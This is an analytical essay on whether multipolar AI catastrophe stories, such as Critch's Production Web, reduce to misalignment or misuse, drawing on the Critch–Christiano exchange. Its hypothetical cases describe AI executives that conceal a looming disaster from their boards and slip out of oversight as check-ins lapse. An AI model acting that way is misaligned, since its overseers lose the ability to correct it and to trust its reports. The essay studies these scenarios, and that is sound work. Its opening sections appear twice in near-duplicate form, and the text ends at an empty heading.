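# Do multipolar AI catastrophe stories depend on misalignment or misuse?

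## What does the objection claim, and which stories is it aimed at?

Most accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) involve either misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its makers never wanted, or misuse, in which a person uses a working system for a harmful end. A smaller body of work describes disasters in a multipolar world, one with many powerful actors or AI systems and none in overall control. In these stories, people lose their influence or their lives even though everyone behaves acceptably. Researchers call this structural risk because the danger comes from the incentives and relations among the actors. Critics doubt that it is a separate kind of danger. They argue that every such story, examined closely, includes a faulty AI system or a person who chose harm.

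The argument centres on the Production Web, a story that Andrew Critch (2021) tells in several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that hold back fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade with one another, and together with robotic manufacturers they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for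 the pace of the deals, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Nobody can make a legal case against companies that supply so many cheap goods, because competition law is based on consumer welfare. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure that they don't serve it, the factories are too well defended, and too necessary for meeting basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The firms gradually use up arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans can no longer survive.

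Critch then retells the story with the roles reassigned. In version 1b, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do; in version 1c, some banks automate themselves and keep the firms' business. The ending stays the same. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce would lead to it whichever firm or machine took which step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front can swap places with people at the back and the group still arrives. Sometimes it is easier to talk the whole group out of the meal than to keep one member away. Critch suspects that, similarly, aligning or shutting down individual AI systems might be harder than changing the pressures around them, and might not be enough.

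His post also describes the flash war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals, and each, as a deterrent, sets its system to answer a perceived attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a variant, the false alarm instead reaches human officers who have public orders to retaliate, and everyone still dies. Gradual disempowerment, a later and related thesis, describes a slower catastrophe in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The objection is aimed at all three.

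### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk is older than these stories. In 2019, AI policy analysts mostly divided the dangers into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk covered harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk covered harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice, for instance to fake a video or guide a flying bomb. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division misses a great deal, because people who use it tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, where they find a person to punish or a system to repair.

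Their historical example is the railway in 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this reading is right, the railways contributed to enormous harm even though they worked as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

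"Accident" or "misuse" describes a case well if the danger would have shrunk a good deal had one engineer been more careful or one malicious user lacked access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in situations where changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. Better data collection and processing might let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, and a state that fears for its deterrent has reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The fighting need not involve an AI system. They leave open how plausible this scenario is.

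Other authors have since split the old accident category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), use four headings:

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs an AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" is very broad here and includes a bias that the system learned in training.
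- Mistakes: the system's outputs cause harm, but the system did not know that they would.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The last of these turns on the word "one". Imagine a thousand misaligned companies, any of which a misaligned rival would have replaced. No single repair prevents the disaster, so it counts as structural, and it is also plainly a case of misalignment. Shah and colleagues accept this: they say that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. So a defender of the Production Web cannot answer the critic just by calling the story structural. (How to share out the blame when both descriptions fit is a question of its own.)

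The labels are also applied inconsistently. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure primarily as a way of looking at any risk, so that it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger is structural. But the post also classes some stories of AI alignment failure as neither accident nor misuse. In these stories, competition drives capable and well-meaning people to hand over control, and the post's reason is that nobody in them is malicious or incompetent. By the 2019 definition they look like accidents, since the systems do what nobody intended, and a critic who thinks misalignment causes the real damage would object to the post's classification for that reason.

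*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) avoids the difficulty by sorting harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether they acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Its "diffusion of responsibility" type covers harm from AI that many creators built and for which no one is uniquely accountable. The Production Web seems to fit this type whether or not its software is misaligned. The classification is therefore useful for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't answer the critic's question.

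### Three things "aligned" can mean

Much of the quarrel hangs on one word. Someone who calls an AI system aligned may be applying any of three standards:

- Approval: the system's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts, approves each of its decisions.
- Intent: the system is trying to do what its principal wants it to do.
- Outcome: what the system brings about serves humanity's considered interests.

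The intent standard comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who describes it in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) as a statement about motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned system can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what it means for a person to want something. This relation between one system and one principal is usually called single-single alignment.

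An invented case shows how the standards differ. A board asks its automated chief executive for more output, and the system proposes new plants one at a time, each of which the board approves. The system has calculated that the plants together will drain the aquifer that the whole region drinks from, including the board members, but it leaves this out of its reports because nobody asked. The system meets the approval standard but fails the intent standard, since the board would certainly have wanted to know. If the system instead reports the danger in full, and the board tells it to go ahead because a rival will drain the aquifer anyway, it meets the approval standard and, at least on the face of it, the intent standard, even though the region still loses its water.

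The objection's meaning depends on how the critic defines "aligned". If a system is aligned only when its outcomes serve humanity's interests, the objection is nearly true by definition, because every catastrophe goes against those interests. Any catastrophe that AI systems bring about then counts as misalignment, and we learn nothing about markets or wars. If a system is aligned whenever the people it works for approve of it, the objection is too easy to refute. A system that keeps its board content while concealing a disaster would count as aligned, and no critic means that. The objection is worth arguing about when "aligned" means intent alignment. In the 2021 debate over the Production Web, the two sides did not always use the word in the same sense.

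### The argument, step by step

Tom Davidson raises the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. He finds that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He therefore regards the idea as a useful way of looking at those two dangers, not as an important danger of its own kind. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made the same objection about multi-agent systems, calling them "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own".

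Spelled out and extended to all the stories, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems do most of the work that leads to the catastrophe.
2. Each of those systems either is trying to do what its principal wants or is not.
3. If enough of them are not, the catastrophe comes from faulty AI, which is to say misalignment.
4. If they are, then systems as capable as these will see the catastrophe coming and tell their principals.
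5. A principal who hears the warning and lets the system carry on has chosen harm, which is misuse or something close to it.
6. So every such catastrophe needs misalignment or misuse, and structural risk is not a separate source of danger.

Steps 2 and 3 are fairly safe. Step 4 requires that the systems be competent as well as well-meaning, because an intent-aligned system can fail to notice what it is about to cause. This seems reasonable to assume for the Production Web, since software that can out-negotiate every human firm should notice that the water is running out. The flash war is more awkward for the critic because it begins with a malfunction, which would most naturally count as a mistake in DeepMind's scheme. The critic then has to either stretch "misalignment" to cover mistakes or say that leaders who tied a threat of annihilation to an unreliable detector had already chosen harm.

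The argument depends most on step 5, which also looks like its least secure step. The board in the aquifer case heard the warning, but it may have sincerely wanted every firm to stop and continued only because it could not get the others to agree. Economists call this a bargaining failure, in which actors do not reach an agreement that they would all prefer to the outcome they get. It is unclear whether the board therefore chose harm. A commenter on the 2022 post about structural risk points out that the law has several grades between intending a harm and causing it by pure accident, including known side effects, recklessness and negligence. The more of these intermediate grades "misuse" includes, the more cases the argument covers, and the less the word has to do with the malicious user it first brings to mind.

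The second horn of Davidson's own dilemma is power concentration, meaning that a few humans hold nearly all power, rather than misuse. Power concentration is an outcome, whereas misuse is something a person does. Davidson allows that an elite could end up with this power by letting markets, competition and cultural change run their course, without anyone setting out to seize it. That would be a disaster for the great majority who lose their say, but there would be no obvious misuser. His version therefore denies that all humans would lose power together, but it does not show that somebody must have meant harm.

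Others reject the conclusion outright. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that individually aligned systems can still form a problematic collective. If that is right, a catastrophe could happen without misalignment or misuse, with every system faithful and no principal wanting the result. But a general claim that this can happen falls short of a worked case in which capable, faithful systems let a problem become a catastrophe.

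### How strong is the claim?

People who say that these stories "depend on" misalignment or misuse may be making any of three claims:

- (a) No such catastrophe happens without misalignment or misuse.
- (b) Misalignment or misuse is the main cause of such catastrophes.
- (c) Fixing misalignment and misuse would be enough to prevent them.

A small real case shows how (a) can hold while (b) fails. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of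 cutting the unit. Count the engineers' choice as misuse in a broad sense. Then there would have been no crash without misuse, and for this one case (a) holds. Now suppose that almost any team in that position, with the same rivals and the same worry about its jobs, would have turned off the brake. The choice is still a necessary link, but it explains little, and replacing the engineers would have left the danger much as it was. The main cause was the pressure. (The supposition is mine to test only against the facts of the case, and those facts do not settle it.)

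## What does the objection claim, and which stories is it aimed at?

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) attributes the catastrophe to either misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its makers never wanted, or misuse, where a person uses a working system to do harm. A smaller body of work describes disasters in a multipolar world, one with many powerful actors or AI systems and none in overall control. In these stories everyone behaves acceptably, but people still lose their influence or their lives. Researchers call this structural risk, because the danger comes from the incentives and relations among the actors. Critics doubt that it is a separate kind of danger. They argue that each of these stories, examined closely, involves misalignment or misuse.

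The argument centres on the Production Web, a story Andrew Critch tells in several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that hold back fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a web that needs nothing from other companies. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages. Banks cannot keep up with the deals,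 so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Hardly anyone can make a legal case against companies that supply so many cheap goods, because competition law is based on consumer welfare. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure that they do not serve it, the factories are too well defended and too entangled with basic needs to be stopped. The firms gradually use up arable land, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, none of which is critical to machines, until humans can no longer survive.

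Critch then retells the story, changing which agents take which steps. In version 1b, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do; in version 1c, some banks automate themselves and keep the firms' business. The ending stays the same. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce would lead to that ending whichever firm or machine took each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front can swap places with people at the back and the group still arrives. Sometimes it is easier to talk the whole group out of the meal than to keep one member away from it. Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would similarly not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the surrounding pressures.

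His post also describes the flash war, in which two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals. As a deterrent, each country sets its system to answer a perceived attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a variant, the false alarm reaches human officers who have public orders to retaliate, with the same result. The later thesis of gradual disempowerment describes a slower process, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Critics aim the objection at all three.

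### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk is older than these stories. In 2019, AI policy analysts mostly divided the dangers into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk covered harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk covered unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones such as faking a video or guiding a flying bomb. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that these two categories miss a great deal, because both tend to focus attention on only the last step in a chain of causes, where there is a person to punish or a system to repair.

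Their historical example is the railways in 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this reading is right, the railways helped cause enormous harm even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

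Accident or misuse describes a case well if the danger would have shrunk a good deal had one malicious user lacked access or one engineer been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were looking for situations in which changing one agent leaves the risk about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. Better data collection and processing might let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, and a state that fears for its deterrent has reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The fighting itself need not involve an AI system. They leave open how plausible this scenario is.

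Other authors have since split the old accident category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), use four headings:

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs an AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" is very broad here and includes a bias that the system learned in training.
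- Mistakes: the system's outputs cause harm, but the system did not know that they would.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The definition of structural risk turns on the word "one". Imagine a thousand misaligned companies, any of which a misaligned rival would have replaced. No single repair prevents the disaster, so it counts as structural, and it is also plainly a case of misalignment. Shah and colleagues accept this: they say that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. So a defender of the Production Web cannot answer the critic just by calling the story structural. (How to share out the blame when both descriptions fit is a question of its own.)

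The labels are also applied inconsistently. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure primarily as a way of looking at any risk, and on that view it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger is structural. But the post also lists some stories of AI alignment failure in which competition drives people to hand over control, and classes them as neither accident nor misuse because nobody in them is malicious or incompetent. By the 2019 definition they look like accidents, since the systems do what nobody intended. A critic who thinks misalignment causes the real damage would object to the post's classification for the same reason.

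*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) avoids the difficulty by classifying harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether they acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. One type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from AI that many creators built and for which no one is uniquely accountable. The Production Web seems to fit this type whether or not its software is misaligned. The classification therefore helps assign responsibility but doesn't answer the critic's question.

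### Three things "aligned" can mean

Much of the quarrel hangs on one word. Someone who calls an AI system aligned may be applying any of three standards:

- Approval: the system's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts, approves each of its decisions.
- Intent: the system is trying to do what its principal wants it to do.
- Outcome: what the system brings about serves humanity's considered interests.

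The intent standard comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned system can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what it means for a person to want something. When one system is aligned with one principal in this sense, it is usually called single-single alignment.

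A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, as an invented case shows. A board asks its automated chief executive for more output, and the system proposes new plants one at a time, each of which the board approves. The system has calculated that together the plants will drain the aquifer that the whole region, including the board members, drinks from, but it leaves this out of its reports because nobody asked. It meets the approval standard but fails the intent standard, since the board would certainly have wanted to know. In a second version, the system reports the danger in full, and the board tells it to go ahead because a rival will drain the aquifer anyway. The system now meets the approval standard and, at least on the face of it, the intent standard, but the region still loses its water.

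How substantive the objection is depends on what the critic means by "aligned". If alignment is judged by outcome, the objection is nearly true by definition, because every catastrophe goes against humanity's interests, and so every catastrophe that AI systems bring about counts as misalignment. We then learn nothing from it about markets or wars. If alignment is judged by approval, the objection is too easy to refute, because a system that keeps its board content while concealing a disaster would count as aligned, and no critic means that. The objection is worth arguing about when "aligned" means intent alignment. The two sides of the 2021 debate over the Production Web did not always use the word in the same sense.

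### The argument, step by step

Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls rough notes. He finds that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans, so he considers the idea a useful way to think about those two dangers but doubts that it is an important separate danger. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own".

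In steps, and for all the stories at once, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems do most of the work that leads to the catastrophe.
2. Each of those systems either is trying to do what its principal wants or is not.
3. If enough of them are not, the catastrophe comes from faulty AI, which is to say misalignment.
4. If they are, then systems as capable as these will see the catastrophe coming and tell their principals.
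5. A principal who hears the warning and lets the system carry on has chosen harm, which is misuse or something close to it.
6. So every such catastrophe needs misalignment or misuse, and structural risk is not a separate source of danger.

Steps 2 and 3 are fairly safe. Step 4 requires the systems to be competent as well as intent-aligned, since an intent-aligned system can still fail to predict what it is about to cause. Competence seems reasonable to assume for the Production Web, because software that can outpace every human firm should be able to detect that the water is running out. The flash war is harder for the critic to account for because it begins with a malfunction, which would most naturally count as a mistake in DeepMind's scheme. The critic then has to stretch "misalignment" to cover mistakes, or argue that leaders had already chosen harm when they tied a threat of annihilation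 to an unreliable detector.

The argument depends most on step 5, which also looks like its least secure step. The board in the aquifer case heard the warning, but it may sincerely have wanted every firm to stop and continued only because it could not get the others to agree. That would be a bargaining failure, in which the actors do not reach an agreement they would all prefer to the outcome they get. It is unclear whether the board would then have chosen harm. A comment under the 2022 post on structural risk points out that the law has several grades between intending a harm and causing it by pure accident, including causing it as a known side effect, through recklessness or through negligence. The more of these grades "misuse" includes, the more cases the argument covers, but the less it has to do with the malicious user the word first brings to mind.

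Davidson's own second horn is power concentration, meaning that a few humans hold nearly all power, rather than misuse. Misuse is something a person does, whereas power concentration is an outcome. He allows that an elite could reach it by letting markets, competition and cultural change run their course, without anyone setting out to seize power. That would be a disaster for the great majority who lose their say, yet it would have no obvious misuser. His version therefore casts doubt on the idea that all humans would lose power together, but it does not show that somebody must have meant harm.

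Others reject the conclusion outright. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that alignment "does not generally compose": systems that are each aligned can still form a problematic collective. If that is right, a catastrophe could happen without misalignment or misuse, with every system faithful and no principal wanting the result. But this general claim falls short of a worked case in which capable, faithful systems let a collective problem become a catastrophe.

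### How strong is the claim?

People who say that these stories "depend on" misalignment or misuse may be making any of three claims:

- (a) No such catastrophe happens without misalignment or misuse.
- (b) Misalignment or misuse is the main cause of such catastrophes.
- (c) Fixing misalignment and misuse would be enough to prevent them.

A fatal crash in early 2018 shows how (a) can hold while (b) fails. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of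 cutting the unit. If the engineers' choice counts as misuse in a broad sense, the crash would not have happened without misuse, so (a) holds for this case. But if almost any team with the same rivals and the same worry about its future would have turned off the brake, then the main cause was the pressure. The engineers' choice was still necessary for the crash, but it explains little, and replacing them would have left the danger much the same. Whether another team would have done the same is a guess.

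If "fixing" means complete success, (a) and (c) are equivalent, since a world free of both faults would have no such catastrophe. They differ if "fixing" means something people can actually do. Researchers might learn how to build aligned systems while firms keep buying unaligned ones that are faster or cheaper; the price or speed disadvantage of aligned systems is known as the alignment tax. Davidson allows that a world could solve the technical problem and still not choose AI that is truthful and on the side of human interests. Fixing one fault can also worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI system that faithfully serves its users also serves the dangerous ones. They think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

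The claims need different evidence, too. One coherent counterexample refutes (a), however unlikely it is, and Davidson grants that there are scenarios in which technical alignment succeeds and all humans lose power anyway. He guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. So he has given up (a) in its strict form and defends something nearer to (b). His estimate rests on his judgement alone. Christiano does not trace all AI danger to misalignment either. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he imagined a civilisation run largely by AI systems that fails to coordinate and ends in nuclear war. He said one could count that as an AI risk in the way one could count nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution.

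Few real cases are on record to help assess (b). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far. The sections below test each of the three claims against the stories, the economics and game theory behind them, and evidence from experiments and the conduct of AI companies.

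## Is the Production Web really a story about misaligned AI?

The argument over the Production Web began in 2021 in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, could not see why the story called for anything beyond ordinary alignment work. She wrote that the management assistants cause disaster because they do not serve the goals of the people who own and use them, and that the same fault would make a single powerful AI dangerous. She allowed that a world of many AI systems could raise other problems. Systems that faithfully serve different users might interact in a way that leaves every user worse off than necessary, and aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already on the market. But she did not find either problem in Critch's story.

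Critch replied by asking whether Kosoy had inferred misalignment from the bad ending or could point to a particular decision in which a particular system went against its owner. He offered to explain how a highly aligned system might have made that decision if someone named one. This was a fair demand, because anyone who infers misalignment from the ending alone is using the outcome standard, which makes the objection true almost by definition.

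### The decisions Christiano asked about

Paul Christiano responded that Critch describes few concrete decisions, which makes it hard to show that any one system is misaligned. So he went through the plot and asked what an aligned system would do at each point.

Critch writes that each company's objective could loosely be called maximising production. People normally want output for the sake of the goods or the dividends, so Christiano first argued that handing the work to an executive system that values output for its own sake is an alignment failure. The only alternative he could think of was a purpose belonging to the whole web rather than to any single system, and Critch had not described one. The story's wording supports Christiano's reading. In it, the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned early in the boom to yield productive business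 practices. Christiano took this as a direct statement that the firms are misaligned. Critch replied that he would have said "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned". That concession nearly settles the question for the published story, though it leaves open whether Critch could tell a version that doesn't need the opaque objectives.

Christiano also asked why the shareholders stop receiving anything. He agreed that competition would push firms to produce a great deal and reinvest most of what they earn. An aligned firm would do the same, and would automate and trade as much as its rivals. But he argued that competition to produce doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. An aligned firm would hold its growing wealth for its owners and use it as they wished. Human traders already compete, and those who produce more gain influence, but they can still spend their own money.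 He asked what would change when aligned AI systems replaced them.

Another commenter offered a partial answer. Companies today pursue a high share price, which can conflict with the good of their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by destroying a rival in which they also own stock. An AI system that maximised the share price could harm the company's owners without disobeying anyone. This is a more believable route to a bad ending than production for its own sake, because companies already do such things. Whether it is misalignment depends on who the principal is. A system that acts for the company, as a legal body with a share price to maintain, is doing its job. But if the system acts for the shareholders, the share price is only a proxy for what they want, and maximising it while knowing that this will kill them is not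 trying to do what they want.

An aligned AI chief executive would presumably also speak up. Christiano asked why it doesn't sit down with the bewildered directors and explain what is happening. Even if it could not change course alone, it would want human help to avoid the ending, because it would also regard that ending as a catastrophe. He conceded that the AI systems, like the humans, might not notice the drift, but he could not tell why they would miss it without a description of how it works.

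The shortage of food, water and oxygen raises the same difficulty. While humans run out of these things, the machines keep building factories and supplying electricity, so the machines can evidently still get what they need. Christiano argued that systems that worked for people would put the same effort into keeping those people alive.

He could think of two explanations. Perhaps aligned executives had at some point delegated to unaligned successors, in which case he agreed with Kosoy. Or perhaps the executives still wanted to benefit humanity but could not afford to, because any firm that did so would lose to its rivals. In that case he wanted to see the actual trade-off. Why couldn't a firm accumulate resources much as its rivals do and let its shareholders decide how to use them? (He thought the cost of doing so was very small, an estimate that rests on how fast people who save less lose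 ground to people who save more.)

### Why the boards stop checking

Critch chose competition as the explanation and described how it would work inside a firm. At first the automated executive and its board hold what he calls alignment check-ins, which bring the executive closer to what the directors want. But the board comes to see that these meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, so it tells the executive more and more often to act without them. If the executive warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well, they reply with something like "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but neither the directors nor their AI systems manage to strike a bargain, partly, Critch says, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

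In this version, every AI executive obeys instructions to go faster, and a board consents to each loss of alignment. Critch argues that these losses accumulate because firms succeed in bargaining over simple objectives, such as more production, but fail to bargain over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values, and ones that reduce output, such as ensuring human survival. He was unsure whether to call such an executive aligned or misaligned in Christiano's sense. He himself described it as highly aligned, because its decisions keep the board "locally happy", given the competition.

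Christiano had no doubt that the systems in the story were misaligned. He called an executive that keeps the board content from day to day while moving ever further from what the directors really want "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He would expect exactly this behavior if researchers made no progress on alignment and firms used the machine-learning systems of the time as executives. By analogy, he argued that someone is not on your side if he takes your belongings and won't give them back unless you check on him every day, or if he behaves well only when you can check and understands that his other actions will kill you. Christiano granted that an aligned system wouldn't automatically succeed at bargaining. But he said the systems in the story knew they had a better option that needed no bargain, which was to benefit their own shareholders, and did not care.

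I think the disagreement is ultimately about what check-ins are for. They might inform a willing executive, for instance by telling it that the directors would rather lose money than deal with a certain supplier. Or they might restrain an executive that would otherwise pursue something else. If check-ins only inform the executive, a board that skips them leaves it to guess what the directors want, and its guesses about delicate matters may well get worse as the world changes. But it would still know that the directors want to breathe. Skipped check-ins can therefore explain how firms with faithful systems stop following people's subtler preferences, which could be a serious loss. They cannot explain why those firms use up the oxygen, unless the check-ins had been restraining a system that never cared about the directors.

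Another commenter thought the answer depended on how much work the check-ins take. If a single team could do one in a couple of days, then the executive is only slightly misaligned at the start, as Critch says. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems grow more capable, whereas Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive. This would explain why they described the same executive so differently. But the amount of work a correction takes is a poor guide to how dangerous the misalignment is, because even an easy correction doesn't help once the board has stopped making it.

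Critch could improve his case by letting the executives speak, as in the second version of the aquifer case. The systems would then be faithful, and only the bargaining would fail. In the story he published, however, the directors can't find out what their companies are doing. The revised story also faces an objection from another participant. Many executives would see the same problem at the same time, so why wouldn't they propose a joint slowdown to their boards and then negotiate it with one another? Carl Shulman, who also took part, thought governments with honest AI advisers would step in before the end.

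### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that he and Christiano were using the word "aligned" differently. He heard Christiano using it as a yes-or-no term, while he himself used it for something a system can have more or less of, or for the process of increasing it. He considered the yes-or-no usage unsafe because it encourages people to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. His example was 0.9999 raised to the millionth power, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ rather than 1.

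Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and added that it is too messy to capture in a single number. He claimed that the systems in the story are very misaligned, and that the story is risky "precisely to the extent" that they are.

What Critch's figure shows depends on what the 0.9999 measures. If it is the chance that a system gets one decision right, the product is the chance that it makes a million independent decisions without a mistake. No human company comes near that standard or needs to. On average, such a system would make 100 bad decisions in a million, and if each cost about as much as a good decision earns, the firm's profits would barely change. The product is the chance of survival only if any one mistake is fatal and nobody can undo it.

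Errors do compound when each step starts from the result of the last. Suppose instead that an executive system keeps revising itself, and that each revision preserves 99.99 per cent of whatever fidelity to the board was there before. After n revisions without correction, the remaining fidelity is 0.9999ⁿ. If a check-in restores it completely, what matters is how many revisions take place between check-ins:

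| Revisions between check-ins | Fidelity just before the next check-in |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% |

Critch's mechanism is at its most persuasive with these invented numbers. If a board twice makes the interval ten times longer, each time for a sensible commercial reason, the figure falls from 99 per cent to 37 per cent. It falls because the board leaves errors uncorrected for longer, even though the system is no worse at revising itself.

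But the system could also correct itself. If it is trying to do what its board wants, it has reason to look for its own errors, ask when it is unsure, and make its next version more faithful. Critch considered this possibility, which he called a basin of convergence around perfect alignment. Systems that start inside the basin move towards perfect alignment, so small errors shrink over time. "Aligned" could then sensibly be a yes-or-no word after all, meaning that a system is inside the basin. Critch doubted that the basin was wide, or that anyone could define it independently of social context, including the bargaining positions of other people with a stake in the outcome. The exchange produced no evidence about the basin's width, and the strength of his figure depends on it.

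A small flaw can also matter because many systems share it. One commenter imagined two AI systems, each giving a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to its own control of resources. Both are "pretty much aligned", but they might end up competing so ruthlessly that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with neither able to do better by changing its own behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium).

This is harder to arrange with only two systems than it sounds. Suppose both goods are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and each system can either grab resources or hold back. Grabbing is the better choice, whatever the other system does, only if 0.1 times the gain in control exceeds 0.9 times the harm to humans. Each grab can therefore do at most one-ninth of the total possible harm, and two grabs can do at most two-ninths. Ten systems could together do all of it. If the stray weight is 0.01, a hundred systems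 are enough, and in general the number needed is 1 divided by the stray weight.

Critch has the stronger argument here. A flaw that would hardly matter in one company can be ruinous across an industry, so the harm need not be proportional to the misalignment. But the harm still depends on the stray weight. If it were zero, and the systems agreed about human values, neither would have any reason to grab. Systems with so much to lose would also have a strong motive to reach an enforceable agreement, and the commenter thought bargaining skill should improve with general capability.

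### What the idea of a RAAP adds

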